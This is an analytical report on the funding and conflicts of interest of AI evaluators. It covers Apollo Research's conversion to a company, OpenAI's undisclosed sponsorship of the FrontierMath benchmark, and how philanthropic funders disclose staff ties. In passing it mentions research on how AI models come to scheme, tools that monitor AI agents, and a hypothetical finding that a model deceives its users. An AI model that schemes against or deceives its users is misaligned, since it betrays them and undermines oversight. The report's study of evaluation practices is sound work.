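Apollo Research started in 2023 as a project of Rethink Priorities, a charity that served as its fiscal sponsor, lending it legal status and handling its money. At launch, it had eight researchers and engineers and estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. Philanthropic funding, including a grant of about $2.2 million from Open Philanthropy, covered part of the need. But in December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for long-term commitments of $1 million or more a year, and reported that its leaders spent much of their time raising funds. By then it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft.

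Apollo Research announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation in January 2026, giving growing demand and scale as the main reasons. It thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet demand for its tests and research, and it expected frontier AI safety to become a large market. Apollo had raised the possibility publicly in 2023 and says it told its philanthropic funders about it throughout. To avoid giving charitable assets away to investors, the new company hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property and bought it at that price.

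The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, with nine other investors, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo named them all but did not say how much it raised. The money was mainly for a product team, which builds tools that monitor AI agents such as coding assistants. Philanthropy still funds part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

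Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, so only one of these positions existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, took it. Mission directors will hold a third of the votes whether the board has three members or six. They can object to decisions, but the other directors could outvote them, and Apollo did not mention a veto. It said it was still working on further safeguards.

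Apollo Research published its conflict-of-interest norms two months before the conversion. They ban payment that depends on the outcome of the work. Apollo also refuses "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so OpenAI could pay Apollo for a test but not invest in it. Apollo also turns down work that would lead to its results being misrepresented.

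These norms do not address investors in Apollo who also own shares in a company it tests. This could realistically happen, because venture investors often back many AI firms. The norms also do not clearly cover pooled industry money, such as the grant Apollo has received from the AI Safety Fund.

Product sales are probably a bigger gap. A purchase is neither a grant nor an investment, and Apollo sells monitoring tools to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which it may also evaluate. If Larkfield sold Corvane monitoring software for $2 million a year and tested its models for $400,000, a harsh report would put the larger software contract at risk too. Product sales could eventually make Apollo less dependent on frontier companies, though. It plans to adapt its tools for a broader market, and losing one AI company would matter less to a firm with hundreds of ordinary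 business customers. But those customers could bias Apollo toward overstating the risk, because people who worry that AI agents scheme are more likely to buy monitoring software.

Apollo does not publish how much the companies it tests pay it, what share of its income this represents, or any cap on that share. Its clients' contracts may partly explain this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, which make the agreements' own terms confidential. An evaluator that signed such a clause would need OpenAI's permission to publish its fee. It could probably still publish the share of its income that comes from all AI companies combined, as FAR.AI has promised to do, because this wouldn't reveal the terms of any one contract.

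It is too early to tell whether investors have changed Apollo Research's work. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo announced that evaluations had become its "second priority", behind research into how scheming arises, and it was recruiting engineers for its monitoring product. It gave a scientific reason for the change, that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that by November it had agreed to put six people inside OpenAI for four months, so it doesn't seem to have been abandoning evaluation for software.

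### Why evaluators charge

When an evaluator tests a rich company's model for free, its donors pay for something the company could easily afford. If Larkfield's six-week test of Corvane's model costs $400,000 and philanthropists cover it, they have $400,000 less for research that no company would buy. FAR.AI and Epoch AI both rely on this argument. It is strongest for private work, such as FAR.AI's confidential tests of unreleased models, because the client gets most of the benefit. When an evaluator publishes its findings, donors can reasonably say they are paying to inform the public, and METR's refusal of payment makes more sense in that case.

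Fees can also be steadier than grants and can grow with the amount of testing that companies want. Apollo struggled in 2024 without long-term donors. The case for fees has weakened somewhat since then, because donors have given more. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, and Epoch received its $22.7 million grant that October. Apollo decided to convert before most of this money appeared, and nobody knows whether the funding will last. If it doesn't, an evaluator that hired a large staff during a few years of generous donations could face more pressure to accept company money, and on worse terms.

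Apollo also wants the evaluation field to resemble established industries, where testers get paid for their work. It favors market fees until the field reaches an ideal state, in which other mechanisms may be promising. OpenAI likewise argues that outside testing needs stable funding. It offers compensation to all of its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and says that payment never depends on results.

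OpenAI counts both direct payment and credits for using its models as compensation. By that definition, an evaluator that refuses fees but accepts free tokens for a test has still been compensated.

### Repeat custom

The ban on contingent payment removes the crudest incentive, but a company can still reward or punish an evaluator through its next contract. Suppose Corvane releases four models a year and pays Larkfield $400,000 to test each one. Larkfield reports that the second model deceives its users. Corvane pays the invoice in full and hires a different evaluator for the third. Corvane has kept to the contract, and outsiders can't tell whether it wanted a more lenient evaluator or a fresh perspective. While drafting the report, Larkfield's staff can foresee that it might lose them the later work.

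Apollo has a continuing relationship like this with OpenAI. According to *About Apollo*, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024 and worked with the company on training against scheming in 2025. In September 2026, Apollo reported on a three-day test of a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and the embedded pilot followed in November. This repeat work gives Apollo a lot to lose if OpenAI stops working with it, in research access as well as any fees. It isn't evidence of bias, because a good evaluator would also attract repeat work.

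AVERI evaluated one of Google's Gemini models in 2026 without compensation. When someone asked on X who had paid, AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, explained his views on funding. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that he was most confident that an explicit policy is better than drifting towards weak standards and money from the companies being audited, and that he cited financial auditing as a warning. AVERI already had a written policy of refusing cash from frontier companies and their executives.

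Brundage did not rule out company money. For large-scale auditing, he raised the idea of a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", or pooled industry funding. Under such a rule, Corvane would still pay the $400,000, but a regulator or another third party would choose the tester, so Larkfield would not lose the next job by annoying Corvane. Rich companies would still pay for their own testing, which is the main benefit of charging. However, someone would need the authority to assign evaluators, and as long as testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes the choice can refuse access.

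Of the existing policies, FAR.AI's cap most directly limits an evaluator's dependence on repeat business from developers. An evaluator at the limit would lose 10% of its revenue if every developer stopped hiring it, a serious but survivable loss. Epoch's large philanthropic income may give it similar protection in practice, but Epoch has not promised to keep its company income low. Apollo's norms cover individual contracts and staff but don't limit how much of its income can come from one client.

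There is some evidence that Apollo will quarrel with a client in public. In December 2026, its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the pilot as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. An evaluator that cared only about its next contract would have complained privately. However, the dispute was about access, and an evaluator might fight harder over access, which it cannot work without, than over the wording of an unwelcome finding.

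Apollo has also negotiated some protection for unwelcome findings. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

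Transluce began its own six-week pilot at OpenAI in December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment for the work, although OpenAI covers computing and provides devices and a workspace. Refusing a fee removes one reason to please OpenAI, but OpenAI still approves which staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce controls the text of its report but can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

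## How OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark stayed undisclosed

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in a paper in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark, and existing models solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch AI kept the problems unpublished, intending to keep them out of models' training data. The paper named no sponsor, although OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and its contract entitled it to the problems and most of the solutions.

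### From the paper to the apology

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper with a new footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). "Support" could have meant free tokens or a few hours of advice, and the footnote didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems.

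In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's involvement, even after the o3 announcement. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and Epoch had even asked them not to discuss the problems by email. Although OpenAI owned the benchmark, most of the mathematicians believed that only Epoch would hold and use their work, according to the post.

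Epoch's silence kept the mathematicians from making an informed choice. Someone worried about the pace of AI might help a nonprofit measure it but refuse to write problems for OpenAI, and someone willing to do both might charge a company more. This harm doesn't depend on whether OpenAI misused the problems.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in reply to the post. He said Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to be open about the funding, especially with the mathematicians. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, quoted Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, who wanted OpenAI to explain its business arrangements with Epoch and say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly.

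### What the contract said

Epoch AI published the main terms later in January in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI had access to the statements and solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing, for which OpenAI would get only the statements. A footnote added that Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had funded an earlier pilot.

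Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Google DeepMind, for example, had to rely on Epoch for a score, while OpenAI could test its own models whenever it liked.

Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement in December. For about six weeks, while FrontierMath's reputation grew, readers did not know who had paid for it. During that time Epoch could publish a very low score for OpenAI but could not name OpenAI as its client, so editorial independence did not ensure disclosure. An evaluator that promises to disclose its funders has to refuse clauses that require a funder's permission to do so.

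OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, according to Besiroglu. That made it hard to enforce. The promise also covered only training, and a company can raise its score in other ways, for instance by testing twenty versions of a model on the problems and developing the one that does best.

OpenAI's Nat McAleese went further than the promise, saying in a statement reproduced by the forum user bruce that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 in any way. He said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after fixing its training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. If this is accurate, it resolves the worry about o3, but it is the company's own account and doesn't cover later models.

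### Two statements about what Epoch could disclose

Besiroglu said in his apology that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. However, Epoch AI wrote in its clarification that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. On a quick reading, the two statements seem to conflict over whether the contract was the reason the mathematicians didn't know.

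The two are compatible if "the funding source" meant OpenAI's name, since Epoch could then have told a mathematician that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Besiroglu's apology supports this reading, because he wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming the lab.

On this reading, Epoch AI was responsible for more of the silence than the apology suggested. The contract explains only why contributors didn't hear OpenAI's name. Many of them never heard that any AI company was involved, which Epoch attributed to its own unsystematic communication.

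The clarification leaves unclear whether Epoch could have told contributors that the sponsor would receive their problems and solutions, which some of them might have cared about more than the funding. It also leaves unclear whether the November paper could have mentioned an unnamed AI company, and why Epoch described the ownership and data access only in January, a month after OpenAI let it announce the partnership. OpenAI's permission may have covered only the funding, or Epoch may not have thought the rest important. Only the contract could settle this, and it doesn't appear to be public.

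### What later tests found

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said in January 2025 that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. Montti reported for Search Engine Journal that Glazer promised to test o3 on problems OpenAI had had "zero prior exposure" to, and said the test would be "airtight". The terms Epoch published shortly afterwards fell short of this promise because OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 held-out problems.

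The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the held-out set an illusion because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch independently assess o3.

Epoch tested o3 after OpenAI released it, and published the result on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). This was not the test Glazer had promised. Epoch used the whole private problem set, including problems OpenAI had seen, and the released model was not the one that had scored 25%.

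The lower score has more ordinary explanations than cheating by OpenAI in December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI ran its tests without Epoch's involvement and on a different selection of problems, 180 instead of 290. OpenAI may also have used better supporting software or let the model compute for longer on each problem. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

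Extra computing can raise a model's score considerably. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the December version of o3 scored 76% on the organisation's visual puzzle benchmark with limited computing and 88% without the limit. Glazer pointed out in the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI's December announcement also gave two FrontierMath scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch's result is close to the lower one. This suggests that OpenAI promoted a score that ordinary users could not reproduce, which is a fair complaint but a different one from training on the answers.

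Results for newer OpenAI models test more directly than o3's whether access helps, because OpenAI had the problems while it was developing those models. If it had exploited its access, they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI holds than on the rest. Epoch AI has published scores on the two groups for three models, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tiers 1–3 are the original problems, and Tier 4 is a later set of harder, research-level ones.

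| Model and problem set | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the 20 problems held out from OpenAI. This comparison is more convincing because OpenAI doesn't have even the statements of those problems, so Romer's objection doesn't apply. The held-out problems may be easier, which Epoch could check by splitting a Google or Anthropic model's results the same way.

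On Tiers 1–3, the gap is in the direction one would expect if access had helped, but Epoch AI found that it was not statistically significant. The smaller group has only 53 problems, so the margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points either way, and a real advantage of ten points could easily go undetected. Overall, the published scores provide no good evidence that OpenAI's sponsorship changed any result, but they can't exclude a modest effect.

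### Epoch's promise and its later work

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to give all contributors access to information about industry funding and data access before they took part. It also promised to publicly disclose benchmark sponsorship and data access agreements without being asked.

Epoch seems to have largely kept the public part of this promise. Months before it released the harder problems that became Tier 4, Epoch announced in its clarification that OpenAI had commissioned them. When Epoch posts about new OpenAI models, it states next to the scores how many problems and solutions OpenAI can see.

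Epoch AI has also disclosed other companies' payments when publishing results for their models. When it tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch reported that xAI had paid for the work and supplied computing credits, that Epoch had signed no non-disclosure agreement, and that it publishes all results regardless of performance. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, although technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems and may have lowered the score. Epoch's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* discloses near the top that Google commissioned the report and that Epoch kept editorial control.

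Epoch's client list shows two pieces of work for OpenAI in 2026, an audit of the FrontierMath data and a "verifier" for a new benchmark. The audit followed the discovery that FrontierMath had far more errors than Epoch had thought. Epoch had estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch fixed 135 and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

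The corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. So there is no obvious sign that the audit favoured OpenAI. The faulty problems probably distorted FrontierMath scores more than anything OpenAI is known to have done with its access. Epoch could also use them to look for leaks, because a model that had memorised a wrong answer from the old key would tend to repeat it, while a model that solved the problem itself would rarely reach the same answer by chance.

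Epoch's disclosure of OpenAI's part in the audit is scattered across several pages. Its client list includes OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* contains the May notice and the sentence "This project is supported by OpenAI", which could refer to the review or to the benchmark as a whole. The page for the corrected version mentions that OpenAI funded the benchmark, but its record of the corrections omits OpenAI's connection to the audit. Readers can find that connection only on a different page from the scores.

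In July 2026, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems. Each problem has a verifier, a computer program that checks whether a proposed solution works. Epoch sells access to the verifiers and uses the money to help cover its costs, mainly payments to mathematicians. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

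These terms are much better than those of 2024. Epoch alone owns the new benchmark, it named the buyer from the start, and OpenAI's rivals can buy the same access. Nobody had solved the problems, so there was no answer key to leak. OpenAI can use a verifier to check thousands of attempts in private, but an answer that passes is very likely to be a real mathematical advance, however many attempts it took. Epoch doesn't give the price, so readers can't tell how much of the benchmark's cost OpenAI covers.

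Outsiders can't easily check whether Epoch has kept the half of its promise that concerned contributors. A mathematician who looks up FrontierMath today will quickly find OpenAI's name, which was impossible in November 2024. But Epoch promised contributors access to the information before they started work, and its public pages don't show what it gives them or when. If Epoch published the notice that new contributors receive, readers could check this half as well.

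## What funders disclose about conflicts on their grant pages

Philanthropic grants can create conflicts of interest, as can company contracts such as OpenAI's with Epoch AI. A foundation employee who picks grantees may have worked for a company that a grantee tests, own shares in it, or be married to someone who works there. Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main donor, requires its staff to declare such ties internally but generally leaves them off its grant pages.

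### A policy reversed in 2017

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, used to disclose its staff's relationships with grantees in its explanations of grants. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the older disclosures from its website. It kept a few because people had already discussed them elsewhere or because they were important to the basic case for a grant.

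Open Philanthropy explained that its view of what was important to share had changed, and that some of the notes seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. It may still publish a tie when this would help other donors learn from its work. These ties matter more to a reader who wants to know whether an AI evaluator is independent of the companies it tests than to a donor choosing a malaria charity, who probably gains little from knowing who is friends with whom. In 2017 there were hardly any such AI evaluators.

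Open Philanthropy did more damage by removing old conflict-of-interest notes from its grant pages than by ceasing to add new ones. Someone who finds no tie listed on the page for a 2016 grant can't tell whether there never was one or Open Philanthropy deleted the note.

Open Philanthropy also argued that if it refused every grant with a personal connection, it would miss some of its best opportunities. That is a good reason to make such grants, but it is irrelevant to whether to tell readers about the connection.

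### How Coefficient Giving handles conflicts now

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a public summary of a longer internal document that applies to all staff. Grant investigators, who look into possible grants and recommend them, have the heaviest duties. Each investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and must update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and people who support the investigator financially.

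Suppose an investigator under these rules used to work at Corvane, the invented AI company, and is now considering a grant to Larkfield, which tests Corvane's models. She puts the old job on her list. The legal team reviews it, consulting the organisation's leaders and, where appropriate, the investigator, and recommends a remedy. The team might only ask her to tell the people who approve the grant, or it might ask for an independent reviewer or for her to recuse herself from the investigation altogether. Before work on the grant starts, she must make sure that her manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy.

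According to the public summary, the remedy for a conflict depends on its strength, the risk of bias or apparent unfairness, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The summary lists no tie that leads automatically to recusal. The same friendship might therefore lead to recusal in a large team but only to disclosure to the approvers in a small one. Few people know enough about AI evaluation to judge grants in it, so the remedies may well be weakest in this field, where company ties are most common.

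In 2025, Open Philanthropy described a list of "material conflicts" that required investigators to take certain steps. In the current summary, the legal team "recommends" measures, but later text still refers to required steps, so practice may not have changed. Coefficient has also added a section that discourages staff from sitting on nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests attending as an observer instead.

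Coefficient bans all staff from trading in companies on an internal restricted list and from trading on important nonpublic information. This is sensible because staff might hear about a damaging test result before the market does. An employee who bought Corvane shares before Coefficient added the company to the list could presumably keep them, although a grant investigator would have to declare them. Coefficient doesn't publish the list, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes, say, Google DeepMind's parent company. Coefficient also asks staff to refuse gifts when they politely can, and requires them to disclose any accepted gift worth more than $50.

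These rules concern the private interests of Coefficient's staff. The summary doesn't cover the interests of the donors whose money they direct.

### Nine grants to evaluators

A sample of nine grants to Apollo Research, Epoch AI and FAR.AI from 2023 to 2025, totaling about $20.5 million, shows roughly what grant pages disclose. The sample does not cover everything these evaluators received. Most of the write-ups are very short. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* explains a $1.5 million grant in four sentences. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funding partner, publishes similar text on its own site, for example in *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* and *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*. The text for the smallest grant comes from Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, an entry in a database that copies funders' records.

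| Evaluator | Amount | Date | Purpose | Staff ties | Ties to AI companies | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $1,535,480 | June 2023 | Startup costs | None mentioned | None mentioned | Open Philanthropy |
| Apollo Research | $2,178,700 | May 2024 | General support | None mentioned | None mentioned | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch AI | $6,922,565 | April 2023 | General support | None mentioned | None mentioned | Open Philanthropy |
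| Epoch AI | $4,132,488 | February 2025 | General support over two years | None mentioned | None mentioned | Good Ventures |
| Epoch AI | $70,000 | March 2025 | Improvements to FrontierMath | None mentioned | None mentioned | Longterm Wiki |
| FAR.AI | $460,000 | Probably July 2023 | General support | None mentioned | None mentioned | Good Ventures |
| FAR.AI | $645,750 | Probably January 2024 | Alignment research projects | None mentioned | Mentor named without his employer | Open Philanthropy |
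| FAR.AI | $2,400,000 | 2024 | Alignment research projects | None mentioned | Mentor named without his employer | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI | $2,160,000 | April 2024 | General support over three years | None mentioned | None mentioned | Good Ventures |

Readers can learn almost nothing from the column on staff ties, because under the 2017 policy a grant page would normally look the same whether the investigator had no ties to Apollo or was married to its director. Open Philanthropy's public table of grants lists title, organisation, focus area, amount and date, but not conflicts. If Open Philanthropy wrote "no conflicts declared" on every grant page where that was true, readers could infer that a conflict had been declared wherever the phrase was missing.

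Open Philanthropy wrote that Ethan Perez would mentor the independent researchers under the two FAR.AI research grants, but did not mention that he worked at Anthropic. Nobody was hiding this, since his employer is easy to look up, and a mentor from a leading company is probably good for the research. But it means that an AI company's employee was helping to guide $3 million of work at an organisation that also tests AI companies' models. FAR.AI's 10% cap applies to company money, so it would not cover this kind of help.

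Open Philanthropy's omission of OpenAI from its description of the $70,000 grant for FrontierMath is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's sponsorship was by then the best-known fact about the benchmark in the AI safety field. Open Philanthropy dated the grant March 2025, two months after Epoch AI apologized over the sponsorship. The money was for a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians do on some of the problems, and for testing to make sure the benchmark fully captures what models can do. This may well have been a good use of charitable money, because the public benefits from a human baseline, but the grant also went toward improving a benchmark that OpenAI owned.

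Even dates and amounts can be hard to establish. Good Ventures dates Epoch's $4.1 million grant to February 2025, but Epoch lists it under April 2024. Good Ventures notes that the amount of FAR.AI's three-year grant "was updated in July 2025", but gives neither the old figure nor a reason for the change.

### METR and Holden Karnofsky

Coefficient Giving seems to have no grant page for METR, and METR doesn't name Coefficient among its funders. METR's donor list is incomplete, so Coefficient may still have funded it. Open Philanthropy did give the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, $265,000 in March 2022 and $1.25 million that November. Both grants were for the centre's general work, and neither grant description mentions a tie to an AI company.

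Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. METR discloses the marriage on its website in *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from his time as an unpaid adviser to METR, and adds that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. A 2024 version of the profile describes him as Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy. A senior figure at the field's leading funder therefore had a conflict of interest, because his family had a stake in two companies that METR was testing.

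This kind of conflict is the hardest for an internal system to handle, though Open Philanthropy may have handled it well. When someone who sets the strategy steps aside from a decision, the colleagues who take over may report to that person, and they know what that person's family owns. An outside reader would want to know who made the decision instead, but grant pages in their present format don't list this.

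### What GiveWell publishes

Karnofsky also co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities that work mostly on health in poor countries. GiveWell has the opposite policy on publishing ties. Its *Relationship Disclosures* page (2013, last updated in May 2025) lists friendships, romances, family ties and financial links between GiveWell's people and the organisations it funds.

In one entry, GiveWell reports that Amodei, who sits on both its board and Anthropic's, recuses herself from any GiveWell board decision about Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl or their organisations. Shah heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Bahl heads Evidence Action, both of which receive GiveWell grants. Both are also trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose some of Anthropic's directors. Amodei recuses herself because Shah and Bahl have some power over who serves alongside her at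 Anthropic, though they do not choose her own seat, and GiveWell's board makes decisions that affect their charities.

A sceptic can check this disclosure because GiveWell names the people and both sides of the tie, and states the remedy. A journalist could ask another board member whether Amodei left the room, for example. The page also includes less flattering entries. In April 2020, GiveWell gave $150,000 to the research firm IDinsight. GiveWell had already hired Shah as its managing director, but he still worked for IDinsight, and his input shaped the decision. Another entry says that a GiveWell employee once rented a flat from a board member of Evidence Action.

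GiveWell's disclosure page doesn't mention that Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, perhaps because he is no longer on the staff or the board. GiveWell also decides which ties are important enough to flag on its main recommendation pages. So far it has chosen none, so readers have to find the separate disclosure page to learn about any of them.

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell are closely connected. As of that update, a Coefficient programme officer sat on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive sat on Coefficient's. It is therefore hard to argue that publishing ties is unworkable for an organisation like Coefficient. Disclosure is easier for GiveWell in one respect, because its staff rarely depend on the charities they assess for their next job. People move constantly between AI companies, evaluators and funders, so a full list for AI grants would be longer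 and more sensitive.

### Other funders of evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes more than Coefficient does about how it decided the size of each grant. Its "recommenders" assess applications. In 2025 they worked in three groups, called tracks, and the fund shows how much of each grant came from each track. Besides its grants to METR and FAR.AI, the fund listed $1,133,000 for Palisade Research and $754,000 for SecureBio, two evaluators without a clear public statement on taking money from companies.

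The Survival and Flourishing Fund's disclosures are weakest on the names of its recommenders. Three of the 12 recommenders in 2025 chose to stay anonymous, and only six of 12 agreed to be named in the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). All of SecureBio's money in 2025 came from the Main Track, where two of the six recommenders were anonymous. Anonymity may protect recommenders from lobbying and from the resentment of rejected applicants, but it also prevents readers from looking up their former employers.

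The fund has conflict rules. In a 2021 round, recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to that applicant. Elizabeth Barnes, who later founded METR, was a recommender in that round. Recusal hurts an applicant less than it would on an ordinary committee, because the process favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about, so another enthusiast can step in. But a recommender with an undeclared tie could also do more harm, because they don't have to persuade anyone else.

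Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI, were recommenders on the Main Track in 2025. MIRI received $1,607,000, of which only $46,000 came from the Main Track and the rest from the Freedom Track. The small Main Track share suggests that Bourgon and Soares recused themselves, although the other four Main Track recommenders may just not have rated MIRI highly. The fund's announcement doesn't mention that Bourgon and Soares work at MIRI. It already puts an asterisk beside any grant that a recommender wants to oppose publicly, and it could easily add another symbol for a declared conflict.

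Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds METR thanks, publishes less. Its *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund that supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview offers potential donors considering more than $100,000 a report on where the money went. It checks a grantee's governance and legal registration before making a grant, but it doesn't seem to have published rules on conflicts among its own staff. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended almost $16 million for Longview's general support in October 2024. That money may have paid for salaries rather than grants, but it connects METR to Coefficient Giving, and METR's donor list doesn't show that connection.

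Funders sometimes publish ties to AI companies as a point in the grantee's favour. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, has a page about Longview's grant to METR's predecessor. The page lists METR's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Barnes's earlier jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI, as strengths. They are strengths, since an evaluator with no access to frontier models and no experience of them would be useless, but a conflict-of-interest note would contain the same facts. Readers are less likely to think about bias when these facts are presented as credentials.

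The Future of Life Institute's grant page, *Alignment Research Center* (2023), is as brief as Open Philanthropy's. It records $1,401,000 for the team that became METR, with a summary of its goals and no mention of ties.

Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum* lists Anthropic and Google among the AI Safety Fund's founders, and their role is its main conflict of interest. It is hard to find public rules on whether the companies behind the fund have a say in who gets a grant, or on how it treats applicants who have criticised one of them. The fund publishes a list of grantees, but this can't answer either question because it leaves out rejected applicants.

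### Privacy, candour and checking

Privacy is a strong reason to keep some ties internal, such as an investigator dating a researcher at Larkfield. A note on the grant page would expose both of them, and the researcher never agreed to the funder's rules. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold ties that are already public, such as a former job at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's 2017 decision applied to all relationships, though it could have withheld only the private ones and continued to publish professional ones. A funder can also describe a tie without naming anyone: "The investigator has a close relative at a company that this grantee tests, and a colleague made the decision."

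Staff may also declare conflicts more honestly if the declarations stay internal, though Open Philanthropy did not make this argument in its policy. Coefficient tells staff to err on the side of disclosure and promises never to hold over-disclosure against them. An investigator who expected her list to appear online might leave out a friendship by deciding it wasn't "close", and her managers would then know less. GiveWell's entry about the rented flat is some evidence that people will report small things even when the public can read them, although nobody knows what they leave out.

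The small size of the field is a better argument against strict recusal than against disclosure. Almost everyone has a tie to somebody, and if the only person who understands a grant steps out, the others may still rely on what she told them before she left. Recusal therefore works less well than it would in a large profession, which favours letting conflicted experts contribute. Disclosure notes on every page could become boilerplate that readers skip, but the more a funder relies on conflicted experts, the more its readers need to know about those conflicts.

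Outsiders can't check whether Coefficient's staff declare their ties, how often the legal team asks for an independent reviewer, or whether anyone has ever been recused from an AI grant. The system may work well, and there is no published evidence that a staff conflict has distorted a grant to an evaluator. But the legal team that judges conflicts works for Coefficient, whose reputation is at stake. Each year, Coefficient could publish how many of its AI grants involved a declared conflict, how many of those went to an independent reviewer and how many led to recusal. These totals would not expose anyone's private life, and zero recusals across dozens of grants would be a warning sign because the field is so close-knit.

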